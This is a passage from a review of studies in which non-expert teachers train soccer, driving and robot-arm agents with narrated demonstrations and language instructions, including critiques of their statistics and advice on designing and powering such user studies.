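| In front of the opponent | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 11% |
| Behind the opponent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 3% |

The last column shows each result divided by the total, 1.40. The program then picks a spot at random using these probabilities, so the player usually runs wide but does not always go to the same place.

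The rule for OR works here because no spot is both far to the left and far to the right, but it can give invalid probabilities when two conditions overlap. A spot that scores 0.8 for "near the teammate" and 0.8 for "near the goal" gets 1.6 for "near the teammate or the goal", and applying NOT to that gives −0.6. The standard formula for independent events, $A + B - AB$, would avoid this problem and give 0.96 for the OR.

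It matters more when the model misses a condition. One player moved to the side while staying close to the teammate with the ball, but said only "to lure the opponent to the side of the field, move around here". The model's program included only "move to the side", so it also allowed spots near the goal, far from the teammate. Suppose a spot near the teammate and one near the goal both score 0.60. Adding "AND near the teammate", with values of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two spots, would change their scores to 0.54 and 0.06, so the program would choose the spot near the teammate nine times as often as the one near the goal.

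Kim and colleagues found that the model generally picked up what players said but often missed what they only showed. This makes it harder to rely on instructions for what matters and demonstrations for how much. Training a structured policy fits its numbers to the recorded actions. Here, the language model instead estimates distances and other thresholds from the transcript and a series of images, and nothing forces the program to reproduce what the teacher did.

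### Repairing the program

The teacher can correct the program without seeing any code. They can select a box or arrow in a diagram of the state machine and say what is wrong with it. They can also watch a virtual player carry out the tactic, pause it, mark a place on the field and describe the correction. For example, the teacher might mark a spot near the touchline and say that the player should run further to the side.

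The language model also writes comments into the program, which the virtual player speaks aloud to explain each step. The system includes these comments in the transcript of the teacher's feedback, which helps the model find the step the teacher is talking about. The model then edits that part of the program. This is less disruptive than *InterPReT*, which generates a completely new policy after each new instruction.

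### Twenty players teach a tactic

Kim and colleagues tested the system with 20 soccer players, whom they describe as non-programmers. Half had played at varsity level or higher, and 13 had some coaching experience. They knew the task very well, and many had practice explaining it. Most people teaching a household robot would not have that practice.

Each player taught one of three tactics in a one-hour session. They watched a tutorial, practised with the controllers and read the rubric they would later use to score the program. They then recorded two narrated demonstrations. They could give feedback once after seeing the diagram and once more after watching the virtual player.

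The study used two measures:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\text{rubric points}}{\text{maximum points}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{intended boxes and arrows in the program}}{\text{all intended boxes and arrows}}$$

The rubric had three or four requirements, such as passing to a teammate, each worth up to two points. A run that earned 2, 2, 1 and 0 points would score 5/8, or 62.5%. To measure completeness, players drew the diagram they had intended and compared it with the program's. If they drew 12 boxes and arrows and the program contained nine of them, it would score 75%.

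Before feedback, the programs averaged 70% correctness and 77% completeness. The standard deviations were 24 and 29 points, so some players got nearly perfect programs and others very poor ones. Because only 20 people took part, the averages are uncertain by more than ten points in either direction.

These scores are probably higher than players would achieve without help, because Kim and colleagues showed players the rubric so that their teaching would cover it. A player who has read "pass to a teammate" on the rubric knows to mention the pass. Players also scored their own programs, and they drew their intended diagram only after seeing the program's diagrams, which may have influenced what they remembered intending. Completeness also does not penalize unnecessary steps, and five players said that the larger diagrams were hard to interpret and often contained redundant parts.

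Every player both acted out the tactic and narrated it, so the study cannot show how much either one helped. Since the model often missed what players showed but did not say, a spoken description with a few marked positions might have worked almost as well as a narrated demonstration. Kim and colleagues could get a first indication by generating new programs from the same recordings, once without the speech and once without the video.

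### Which narrations worked

Kim and colleagues looked for patterns in the narrations of the ten players whose programs scored above 80% on correctness or completeness. Nine players stated the purpose of an action, for example that a pass would let the teammate score. Seven described more than one possible outcome. One said he would shoot if the shot was open, pass if it was not, and dribble a bit first if a defender covered him.

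Among the other ten players, three did not explain their reasons and four did not consider alternatives. Kim and colleagues present this as the opposite of what the successful players did, but the contrast may be small. If the rest of the group did do these things, seven of the ten explained their reasons, compared with nine of the ten successful players, and six considered alternatives, compared with seven. Differences of one or two people could easily be due to chance.

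Stating a purpose and describing alternatives are both still sensible habits. The model can use a stated purpose to work out which condition an action depends on. Alternatives give the program something to do when the first choice is impossible. In the example, dribbling would free a player whose pass and shot are both blocked. PUMICE asked its users for missing alternatives, but the soccer system accepted each narration as given and did not prompt anyone who forgot one.

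### What feedback changed

Most players gave feedback once, three gave it twice and one gave none. The table shows the average gains, with intervals calculated from the standard deviations that Kim and colleagues report.

| Measure | Players in the analysis | Average gain | 95% interval | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 12 | 16.7 points | −7 to 40 | 0.03 |
| Correctness | 18 | 6.9 points | −4 to 18 | 0.10 |

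Kim and colleagues call the gain in completeness significant and the gain in correctness a positive trend. Their one-sided test looks only for improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that feedback makes programs worse, would roughly double the p-values to 0.06 and 0.20. That possibility was real, because the standard deviation of the completeness gains was 36.5 points, more than twice the average. (The paper's discussion gives 18.5, which is actually the median gain.)

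It is also unclear why the completeness result includes only 12 of the 20 players. The researchers excluded one player whose program was already perfect, and the statistical test they used normally drops people whose score does not change. If the other missing players were dropped because their scores did not change, the average gain across all 20 was about ten points.

Players' ratings improved more clearly. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the diagram reflected their intentions rose from 4.7 to 5.4. Their agreement that the diagram and the virtual player were accurate enough to teach someone else rose from 3.5, slightly below neutral, to 4.6. But the players knew they had just corrected the program, which may have made them more generous.

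### Why some programs did not improve

Seven players saw no improvement on either measure. Kim and colleagues found three causes, and one player was apparently affected by two of them.

Four of the programs got stuck because a condition never became true. The virtual player stopped, and the system did not show which condition it was waiting for, so the teacher could not tell what to correct. A program can wait forever, whereas a neural network always produces some action, even if a bad one. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model add code that detects when a program is stuck and reports the cause.

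Two players wanted the virtual player to run along a curve, but the available functions only produced direct routes, so no feedback could fix the problem. A missing function has the same effect here as a missing link in a structured policy, except that the teacher sees a clear failure.

In the remaining two cases, the model deleted parts of the program that the players wanted to keep. The researchers had left the original recordings out of the second repair request to save time, but the players assumed the system still had them. One player ended their feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model shortened the program accordingly. Including the earlier recordings would probably prevent most such mistakes, and current models can process far more text and video at once.

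### The cost of a new task

Nineteen of the 20 players found the system easy to teach, but only because the researchers had prepared the soccer functions in advance, using their own experience of competitive play to decide which actions and conditions a coach would need. Even so, eight players complained that the virtual teammates and opponents behaved unrealistically, for example, that the defenders were too slow to pressure them.

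Kim and colleagues also wrote functions for a factory task in which a robot brings boxes to a worker. The new conditions included whether the worker had raised a hand and whether a box was already packed. Three people taught the system how the robot and worker should cooperate, and all three got programs that did what they wanted. The method can therefore work outside soccer, though three people are too few to estimate how often.

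The functions also limit what a teacher can explain. A coach can teach the virtual player when to shoot, but not how to strike the ball, because shooting is a single ready-made action in the program. For a robot, engineers would have to supply skills such as grasping a box, or train them separately from demonstrations.

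## Checking what the agent learned and deciding when to stop

The soccer players could point to a wrong box in a diagram, and a stuck program visibly stopped. A driving agent always produces some action, so its teacher has to look harder for mistakes. In *InterPReT*, teachers can read an English summary of the agent's strategy and watch test drives from any starting point on the track. If they find a fault, they decide whether to fix it with a new instruction or demonstration, then retrain the agent.

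### Reading the strategy summary

GPT-5 mini has to describe each policy in English before it writes the code, and Zhu and colleagues show this description to the teacher. The description covers which quantities affect the steering, gas and brake, and includes some constants.

One participant without coding experience read in the summary that the agent aimed for a speed of 25 when a sharp corner was close ("border=1") and 85 otherwise. The participant then used this name in an instruction to accelerate to maximum speed on straight roads or if "the corner is not sharp (border <0.4) ahead". GPT-5 mini turned the instruction into a condition in the program that tested whether the highest `border` value on the road ahead was below 0.4.

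The threshold probably did less than the participant expected. Each stretch of road either has a corner marker or doesn't, so the highest value should always be 0 or 1, and a threshold of 0.9 would have the same effect as 0.4. The participant seems to have read `border` as a measure of how sharp the corner is. The summary included the right name but not the range of values.

GPT-5 mini also writes the summary before training. If the target speeds of 25 and 85 are adjustable, training may change them and make the summary out of date. A new demonstration changes the weights but not the structure that the summary describes. Teachers can use the summary to check what the agent takes into account, but not how strongly it responds. Zhu and colleagues call this feedback "still very primitive".

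### Choosing between an instruction and a demonstration

The table suggests repairs for common faults. It follows from how *InterPReT* trains its agents, and nobody has tested it as advice for teachers.

| What the teacher finds | Likely cause | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores wet patches, and the summary does not mention them | A missing link | An instruction |
| The summary mentions corners, but the agent brakes too gently | A poorly fitted weight | Demonstrations with firmer braking, and removal of the gentle ones |
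| The agent fails only when it starts near the edge | No recording of that situation, or no rule for it | A demonstration from the edge, then an instruction if that fails |
| The steering gets worse after an instruction about braking | A side effect of rewriting the program | Comparison of the old and new summaries, then a reworded instruction |

The interface lets teachers set aside a demonstration and restore it later. If the agent improves without it, that demonstration was probably the problem. The agent's weights are retrained for this test, but its structure stays the same. Setting aside an instruction is a less reliable test because GPT-5 mini then writes a new program.

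### Why the pilot agent wobbled

Some faults do not fit the table. In pilot tests, the agent also received the car's angular velocity (how fast the car is rotating), which the language model linked to the steering to reduce wobbling. The weight on this link should be negative, so that the agent steers slightly left when the car swings right. But training made it positive, and the car wobbled more. Zhu explains that drivers steer right in a right-hand bend while the car is also rotating right, so the two occur together in the recordings.

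A simplified policy shows how this happens. Suppose steering is $w \times \omega$, where $\omega$ is the angular velocity and positive values mean right. The recordings contain 100 moments in bends, with $\omega = 0.6$ and steering of 0.3. They also contain 10 moments on straights when the driver corrected a swing, with $\omega = 0.2$ and steering of −0.1. The weight that fits best is

$$w = \frac{100 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.1}{100 \times 0.6^2 + 10 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{17.8}{36.4} \approx 0.49$$

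When the car swings to the right on a straight road, this policy steers further right and makes the swing worse.

The summary can include the fact that the steering depends on the car's rotation, but it would not reveal the mistake, because GPT-5 mini wrote it when the weight still had its initial value, which was presumably negative. A test drive would show that the car wobbles, but not why. Many teachers would respond by recording more laps, but twice as many laps of the same kind would contain 200 moments in bends and 20 corrections, which give the same weight. The weight would become negative only with more than 900 corrections for every 100 moments in bends. Driving more smoothly would make the problem worse, because the recordings would contain fewer corrections.

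The policy needs another way to account for steering in bends. If the teacher adds "follow the curve of the road", the language model might include the road's curvature, $c$:

$$\text{steer} = a\,c + w\,\omega$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.6 in the bends and zero on the straights. The ten corrections now determine $w$ on their own, as −0.1/0.2 = −0.5. The bends then give $a = 1$, since 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The same recordings now produce the right sign. Without any corrections, the bends would show only that $a + w = 0.5$, which a positive $w$ could also satisfy. The teacher therefore needs both the instruction and a few recoveries. (The real pilot policy probably had other information about the road, so its problem was less clear-cut.)

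A layperson is unlikely to work this out. Zhu acknowledges that the teacher has to monitor learning closely and reason about why the agent performs poorly. A simple safeguard would be to compare the sign of every weight before and after training and report any that changed. Some of these changes would be improvements, because the language model's initial guess can also be wrong.

### Watching the agent may not reveal the fault

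People can misread a robot's behaviour even when the fault is much simpler. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, asked 12 people to improve a robot arm that carried a mug across a table. They knew the robot's four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid a laptop, and avoid people. The existing demonstrations had neglected one of these goals. Before giving three new demonstrations, participants received no information, watched the robot's own attempt, or received a sentence naming the neglected goal. Everyone tried all three conditions.

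After watching the robot, participants often emphasized the wrong goal in their demonstrations. Retraining with the new demonstrations lowered the robot's score by 0.016 in this condition and by 0.018 when participants had received no information, but raised it by 0.021 when they had received the sentence. The sentence condition differed from the other two by a statistically significant amount, but all the changes were small on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best routes.

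The sentence helped largely because it told the learning system what the new demonstrations were about. Merker and colleagues model the probability of a demonstrated route $\tau$ like this:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ measures one aspect of the route, such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much that aspect matters, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the teacher paid to it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the route carries no information about $\theta_i$. After the sentence about the laptop, the system gave the new demonstrations a high $\beta$ for the laptop and a low one for everything else, and did the reverse for the old demonstrations. Without this weighting, the score in the sentence condition fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three, the differences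 were no longer significant. The benefit of the weighting supports Zhu's proposal to let teachers mark a demonstration as an example of one instruction.

Participants did not clearly prefer the more effective feedback. Five preferred the sentence, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no information. Some of those who liked watching said it gave them a specific path to correct. The sentence may be less reliable in practice than in the study, where it always named the right goal. A real system would have to infer the goal, for example from how much the distance to the laptop varied between demonstrations.

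### Showing a sample of successes and failures

Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, got better results by choosing which of the robot's attempts to show its teachers. They asked 26 people to teach a simulated robot to reach a goal from any square on a grid. Participants gave five demonstrations per round for up to ten rounds. One group watched five of the robot's routes, called explanatory trajectories, after each round, while the other saw such routes only at the end of the study. Both groups saw a performance score, the percentage of squares from which the robot reached a goal.

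The system picked routes so that the sample reflected the robot's overall mix of successes and failures. If the robot succeeded from 70% of squares, an exactly proportional sample of five routes would contain 3.5 successes and 1.5 failures. The system rounded the failures up, so the teacher would see three successes and two failures.

Everyone who saw the routes during teaching reached a score of 100%. In the other group, six people used all ten rounds, and four of them never reached 100%. Seeing the routes also significantly improved teaching efficiency (the score divided by the number of demonstrations). One participant who didn't see the routes "saw no change" in the score and gave up. People could tell from the score that the robot still needed teaching, but not where it went wrong.

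Gu and colleagues also tested how well people understood the robot by asking them to predict what it would do from five random squares. The table gives the average number of correct predictions.

| Prediction | Routes shown during teaching | Routes shown only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, after the first round | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Next move, after the last round | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Final destination, after the first round | 3.3 | 1.9 |
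| Final destination, after the last round | 4.8 | 3.9 |

All four differences were significant, though a data error removed six people from the results for destinations. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the robot, how they rated their own teaching, or how well they thought they understood the robot, even though one group understood it better.

The score counted reaching either goal as a success, even though participants had to teach the robot to go to a preferred goal when it was close enough and to a second goal otherwise. A robot that always went to the second goal would have scored 100%.

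The results may not carry over to *InterPReT*, where teachers choose the starting points for test drives. Gu and colleagues note that Sena and Howard found no significant benefit from showing the robot's behaviour at starting points that users chose or had already taught. Teachers may test the same situations they demonstrated, because those are the ones they have in mind. *InterPReT* could instead run many test drives in the background and show the teacher a few, including some failures.

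### A robot that chooses the next demonstration

A robot can also ask for specific demonstrations. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests demonstrations in order of difficulty. In the user study, a simulated robot arm had to push a cube around an obstacle to a target. The method first collects one complete demonstration, then asks people to demonstrate from starting points close to the target and gradually moves those points further away. Between requests, the robot practises by trial and error.

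The study randomly divided 26 people between this method and an existing one, EARLY, which requests demonstrations where the robot is most uncertain. It had four phases, with ten successful demonstrations in each:

1. Participants chose the starting points themselves.
2. The robot chose them.
3. Participants chose again.
4. Participants taught a new task with a second obstacle.

In the second phase, the new method took about 60% less time than EARLY, and even the slowest person using it was faster than the fastest person using EARLY. The median number of failed attempts was 5, compared with 11 for EARLY. However, some of this advantage comes from asking for shorter demonstrations, since pushing a cube a short distance is quicker and easier than pushing it all the way. Workload ratings did not differ significantly.

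The later phases tested whether people had become better teachers. The table gives the median success rates of robots trained on demonstrations from those phases.

| Measure | New method | EARLY |
|---|---|---|
| Success after phase 3 | 90% | 0% |
| Individual gain from phase 1 to phase 3 | 15 points | 0 points |
| Success on the new task | 45% | 0% |

All three differences were significant, but the two groups' demonstrations were used to train different learning algorithms. In a separate test with an expert's demonstrations, the new algorithm reached 100% success on the first task, while EARLY reached only about 40%. Much of the difference after phase 3 may therefore come from the algorithm. The individual gains are a fairer comparison, but EARLY's success rates were often too low to show a modest improvement in teaching. Training the same algorithm on both groups' demonstrations would show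 whether one group had learned to teach better.

The participants' own descriptions offer some support. About 62% of those using the new method noticed that it moved from easy to hard situations, and 54% said they had changed their teaching afterwards. With EARLY, only 8% recognized that the robot was asking about situations where it was unsure, and 38% said they had changed their teaching.

Neither Gu and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues let teachers give instructions, so their studies cannot show whether this kind of feedback would help people choose between an instruction and a demonstration. Their participants also had more technical experience than most laypeople. In the study by Hou and colleagues, 10 of the 26 had extensive machine learning experience.

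### How much agents improved from one policy to the next

The agents in the driving study did improve as people went through the loop. Zhu and colleagues tested every policy that the instruction group had trained, using the standard start on the familiar track, and fitted this model:

$$\text{speed} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n + u_p$$

$n$ is the policy's place in the person's sequence, and $u_p$ accounts for some people's agents being faster throughout. The estimate for $\beta_1$ is 1.2, so average speed rose by 1.2 units with each new policy (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0, p = 0.003). At that rate, a person's sixth policy would be 6 units faster than their first. Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to people giving more targeted demonstrations and instructions after seeing what the agent did.

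Another possible explanation is that participants got better at the controls, since they began teaching after only a few minutes of practice. Users of Mobile ALOHA became much faster within five attempts, so the driving participants probably kept improving too. Practice would have a smaller effect on the agent, because *InterPReT* weights all demonstrations equally and the clumsy early laps stay in the data unless the teacher removes them. But new laps also add data, which can improve a policy even if the driver gets no better.

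Participants may also have become better at choosing what to demonstrate. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, novices received guidance while teaching a motor skill with only eight demonstrations. Robot learning improved by 89% on that skill and by 70% on skills the training had not included. Teachers can therefore improve a lot in a short time, though unguided practice would presumably help less.

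The decision to stop could make speeds appear to rise even if teaching did not improve. Suppose each new policy has an even chance of scoring 40 or 60, regardless of earlier scores, and the teacher stops at the first 60. Anyone who trains three policies will have scores of 40, 40 and 60, an apparent gain of 10 units per policy. Participants in the driving study wanted a fast agent and chose when to stop, so this effect probably explains part of the gain in speed.

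Practice, extra data and the stopping rule could together account for the whole 1.2-unit gain, so it is weak evidence that the summary or the instructions helped. Zhu and colleagues report the gain only for the instruction group. If the demonstration-only group improved just as quickly, the summary and instructions probably did not cause it. The researchers could also fit each person's last program to their first demonstrations, and their first program to all their demonstrations, to see whether the revised program or the extra demonstrations contributed more.

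### What teachers thought of their agents

After submitting their final agent, participants rated how well they expected it to drive on the familiar track and on new ones, apparently on a 1-to-7 scale. The intervals in the table are calculated from the standard deviations Zhu reports.

| Track | Instructions and demonstrations | Demonstrations only | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.35 | 4.29 | 1.06 (0.0 to 2.1) |
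| New | 4.53 | 3.94 | 0.59 (−0.8 to 2.0) |

The median rating for the familiar track was 5 in both groups, but the distributions differed significantly (p = 0.039). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who gave instructions would have the higher rating about 70% of the time, counting each tie as half.

The difference for new tracks was not significant, but the published test contains an error. Zhu and colleagues report t(14.16) = −0.979 and p = 0.344. The means and standard deviations in the same sentence of their paper give |t| ≈ 0.87 with 32 degrees of freedom and p ≈ 0.39, which is also not significant. This kind of test cannot have fewer than 16 degrees of freedom with 17 people in each group, so the printed result probably comes from incomplete or different data.

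The test also does not match the hypothesis that "Users perceive InterPReT to perform better than them". The hypothesis compares the agent with its teacher, but the test compares one group's ratings with the other's. Participants could rate their agent highly and still think they drove better themselves. To test the hypothesis as worded, the researchers would also need to ask people to rate their own driving. They could then check those ratings against the recordings, which show how fast each person drove.

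According to Zhu and colleagues, people recognized that the agents trained with *InterPReT* were better, but could not tell what would help the agents on new tracks. The ratings only weakly support this, because the two differences in the table are too imprecise to show that people judged new tracks differently from the familiar one. The *InterPReT* agents did perform better on new tracks, but participants had never seen their agent drive on one, so those ratings were guesses.

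The higher ratings on the familiar track also need explaining, because the two groups' agents had similar average speeds there in the standard test. Participants may have noticed that their agents handled unusual starts better. They may also have rated an agent more highly because they had explained the task to it and read a sensible summary. In the driving study by Abi Nader and colleagues, people found a car that learned from language easier to understand than one that learned from nudges, although both learned about equally badly.

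Teachers can think a robot is making progress when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot learned nothing, but its gaze and scripted reactions led teachers to adjust their demonstrations as if it were learning.

### How many test drives are enough

To decide when to stop, teachers need to be able to tell a good agent from a bad one. The correlation between each teacher's rating and their agent's measured speed would be more informative about this ability than group averages, which do not show whether individual teachers have it.

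Participants in the driving study had to run at least four test drives before stopping. Suppose an agent fails from a share $f$ of possible starting points. The chance that it passes $n$ tests from randomly chosen starts is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If the agent fails from half of all starts ($f = 0.5$), it still has a 6% chance of passing all four tests, so four successes are too few to rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, it takes 29 successes in a row to show that the failure rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%.

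Repeating a test from the same start gives no new information, because the agent always drives the same way in the same situation. Few teachers would watch 59 different drives, but a computer could run them automatically and show only the failures. These tests would still cover only the familiar track.

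## Designing a study that can show whether the words helped

A teacher can use test drives to judge how good an agent is, but not whether it would have been worse without the instructions. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who gave instructions with people who did not, and the groups must not differ in any other way. In the driving study, the people who typed instructions also taught a structured policy, while the others taught a generic network. The first group's agents drove better on new tracks, but that could be due to the instructions, the structure or the two together.

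### Four groups instead of two

Researchers can separate these explanations with a two-by-two design that varies the instructions and the policy independently. New participants teach the agent in every group, so that everyone responds to the agent they are training.

| | Generic network | Structured policy |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | Ordinary behaviour cloning, as the baseline | A language model writes the structure from the researchers' task description. This group shows what the structure and the model's own knowledge achieve. |
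| Instructions | The language model turns the teacher's words into inputs for the network. This group shows what the words achieve without a structure. | The full method |

The made-up average speeds below show why all four groups matter.

| Scenario | Neither | Structure only | Instructions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words matter | 40 | 41 | 42 | 48 |
| The words do nothing | 40 | 48 | 40 | 48 |

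In both scenarios, the full method beats the baseline by 8 points, about the same advantage Zhu and colleagues measured on new tracks. Instructions add 7 points to a structured policy and 2 to a generic network in the top row, but nothing to either in the bottom row. A study with only the "neither" and "both" groups cannot distinguish these scenarios.

Each comparison group also needs a good version of its method. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, warn that reviewers often reject studies with an unfair "strawman" baseline. Users of *InterPReT* can replace a bad program by changing their instructions, and they can read a strategy summary. People in the structure-only group should also have a way to replace a bad program and should get the same kind of summary.

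Writing instructions might also change how people demonstrate. Someone who has just typed "brake before the corner" may brake earlier on the next lap. To check this, researchers could ask all participants to write their advice before teaching, but pass it to the agent in only two of the four groups. They could also retrain some agents with another participant's sentences. If those agents drive equally well, the teacher's own words probably contributed little beyond general driving advice.

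### What to hold equal

People who type instructions have less time to demonstrate, so researchers have to decide what to keep the same across groups. That choice determines which question the study answers.

| Held equal | Question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Which method learns more from the same recordings? | The recordings may suit the method that people were teaching when they made them. |
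| Teaching time | What can a person achieve in, say, ten minutes? | Slow software counts against the instructions. |
| Final performance | How much teaching does a good agent require? | Some people never produce a good agent. |

To match demonstrations fairly, researchers can collect recordings in every group and train every kind of policy on all of them.

Dai and colleagues matched teaching time by giving people five minutes with each method, including the time needed to attach markers. The same limit would have put *InterPReT* at a disadvantage, because producing a single new policy could take more than five minutes. Researchers should record waiting time separately from the time people spend driving and typing, because faster models will shorten only the wait.

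Matching on performance requires a fixed standard, such as the agent finishing the task from 18 of 20 starting points in an automatic test. Some people will give up before their agent passes, and dropping them from the analysis would make a difficult method look quick. If someone stops after 15 minutes, the analysis should treat the time they needed as "more than 15 minutes".

### Separate groups or the same people twice

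If each person tries both methods, differences in driving skill largely cancel out, and the study needs fewer people. In an example from *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022), an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations requires 152 people split between two groups, or 40 people who each try both conditions.

The saving depends on how similar each person's two results are. If $d$ is the difference between the methods in standard deviations and $r$ the correlation between the two results, the size of the difference that matters for the repeated design is

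$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

The figure of 40 is for a correlation of 0.5. The study would need about 77 people if there were no correlation, and only about 17 if the correlation were 0.8.

When each participant uses both methods, the order can affect the results. People get better at the controls, get tired, and remember what they explained earlier. The usual remedy is to have half the participants start with each method. This balances out general practice, but not an effect that carries over from only one of the methods to the other. If typing instructions makes people drive more carefully afterwards, the demonstration-only method benefits whenever it comes second, and the comparison will underestimate the value of the words.

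Teaching skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks. In *Investigating Strategies Enabling Novice Users to Teach Plannable Hierarchical Tasks to Robots*, Moorman, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied whether people break a task into steps that a robot can reuse, such as scooping sand and then pouring it. Only 36% of 28 participants did so without prompting. In a later experiment, another 28 people practised teaching in several settings. They then did as well at breaking down an unfamiliar task as people who had watched an expert teach it.

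Separate groups are therefore safer for measuring what instructions add to a whole teaching session. If researchers use the same people twice, they can check the result by comparing only the first sessions, though this comparison is less precise.

### Who teaches, and whose agent it is

"Non-expert" can refer to at least three kinds of inexperience: with the task, with the controls, and with machine learning or robots. Kim and colleagues' soccer players knew their task very well but were not programmers. Most participants in the *CIVIL* study had already interacted with robots. Researchers studying household users should ask about each kind of experience separately and decide how much of each to allow before recruiting.

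Random assignment can produce unbalanced groups in a small study. All four frequent gamers in the driving study ended up in the demonstration-only group. With 17 people per group, chance alone would put all four in the same group about one time in ten. Researchers can prevent this by sorting people by gaming experience and then randomizing within each category.

Researchers should train a separate agent for each teacher. Pooling everyone's demonstrations, as the *CIVIL* study did, hides how much the results vary from person to person. It can also especially hurt agents trained on demonstrations alone, for instance if half the teachers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Retraining on the same pool three times measures the randomness of training, but not how the results would change with other teachers. If one person's data are too few to train an agent, researchers could group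 ten teachers into five pairs and train five independent agents per method.

Thousands of test runs do not make up for a small number of teachers. If $N$ agents each drive $m$ times, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in results comes from differences between agents, the number of independent runs with the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The driving study had 34 agents with 518 runs each. If $\rho$ were 0.3, those 17,612 runs would give as much information as about 113 independent runs. Ten runs per agent would give as much as about 92. Beyond ten runs per agent, another teacher adds far more information than another hundred runs, although extra runs still help in finding rare failures.

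### Fixing the tests and timing the ratings

Researchers can make an agent look better by choosing favourable tests after seeing it drive. To rule this out, they can preregister the study, which means publishing the plan before collecting data. According to Hoffman and Zhao, a preregistration usually includes the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and statistical tests. For a study of taught agents, it should also name the test tracks, starting positions, noise levels, time limit and version of the language model. It should name the main comparison too, because a study with four groups and several tests gives researchers many chances to find one significant difference.

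The sample size and the exclusion rule both belong in the plan. Deciding whether to recruit more people after seeing the results greatly increases the risk of a false positive. A rule such as "exclude anyone whose agent scores below 10" is reasonable if the researchers set it in advance, but it can change the result if they choose it afterwards.

The timing of ratings affects what they measure. Before any test drive, a rating reflects how much people trust the method. After test drives on the familiar track, it also reflects what they have seen, but a rating for new tracks is still a prediction. People can judge the agent's driving on new tracks only after watching it there. Researchers could collect ratings at all three points to see whether people revise their opinion when an agent fails.

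People may rate an agent generously just because they explained the task to it. To prevent this, researchers could show participants unlabelled recordings of several agents, including the one they taught, and ask them to rate the driving. Experimenters may also reveal which method they hope will win, so Hoffman and Zhao suggest that a second experimenter, who does not know which method a participant used, take over for the later part of the session.

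### When the aim is to show no difference

Some hypotheses predict that a difference will be absent or unimportant, for example that typing instructions does not make a system less pleasant to use. A non-significant result is not enough for this, so researchers set a margin $\Delta$ for the largest difference that would not matter. Writing $\mu_1$ for the average with instructions and $\mu_0$ for the average without, the two common claims are

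$$\text{equivalence: } -\Delta < \mu_1 - \mu_0 < \Delta \qquad \text{non-inferiority: } \mu_1 - \mu_0 > -\Delta$$

Non-inferiority means that the new method is not worse by more than the margin $\Delta$, though it may be much better. At the usual 5% level, two methods are equivalent if the entire 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with a margin of half a point on a mood scale. With 15 people per group, the difference is −0.32 and the interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so a meaningful difference remains possible. With 200 per group and the same averages, the interval narrows to between −0.498 and −0.142. The groups now count as equivalent even though they differ significantly, because the difference is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

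All of this depends on choosing the margin without looking at the data. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe an extreme case in which a researcher calculates the interval first and then picks a margin just outside it. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, the researcher could pick a margin of 0.51. This always finds equivalence, however much the methods differ. The driving study doesn't explain why it used a margin of 9 speed units, so readers cannot tell how well that margin protects against a false finding of equivalence.

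A margin can also be unreasonable even if researchers state it in advance. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials in which the drug ximelagatran met the goal of being no more than two percentage points worse than warfarin at preventing strokes and similar events. Advisers to the US drug regulator later judged the margin too generous, and the regulator refused approval, partly because of possible liver damage. In another case, the makers of an inhaled insulin had set no margin, but the regulator accepted the drug as non-inferior because the result met the standard margin for insulins.

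Studies of robot teaching have no such standard, so researchers have to justify a margin based on the use they have in mind. For the driving study, a margin of 4 units, about half the advantage on new tracks, would be easier to defend than one of 9. But a narrower margin requires more people. Assuming no true difference and the spread of final speeds in that study, Lakens's formula gives about 30 people per group for a margin of 9 and about 150 for a margin of 4. With 17 people per group, a test would have shown equivalence only about 40% of the time, even with a margin of 9.

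### How many people a study needs

Few studies in the field explain how their sample size was chosen. Bartlett and colleagues found that only five of 68 papers included a power analysis. The papers came from two robotics conferences in 2019 and 2020, and all involved experiments on people. Power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. According to Hoffman and Zhao, a study with 15 people per group has only 26% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, a common benchmark for a medium effect, and would need 64 per group to reach 80%.

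Small samples are common in neighbouring fields too. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a survey that found a median of 20 participants in user studies at leading venues such as CHI, a human-computer interaction conference.

For two separate groups, 80% power and a 5% significance level, the number of people per group is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} + 1 \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2} + 1$$

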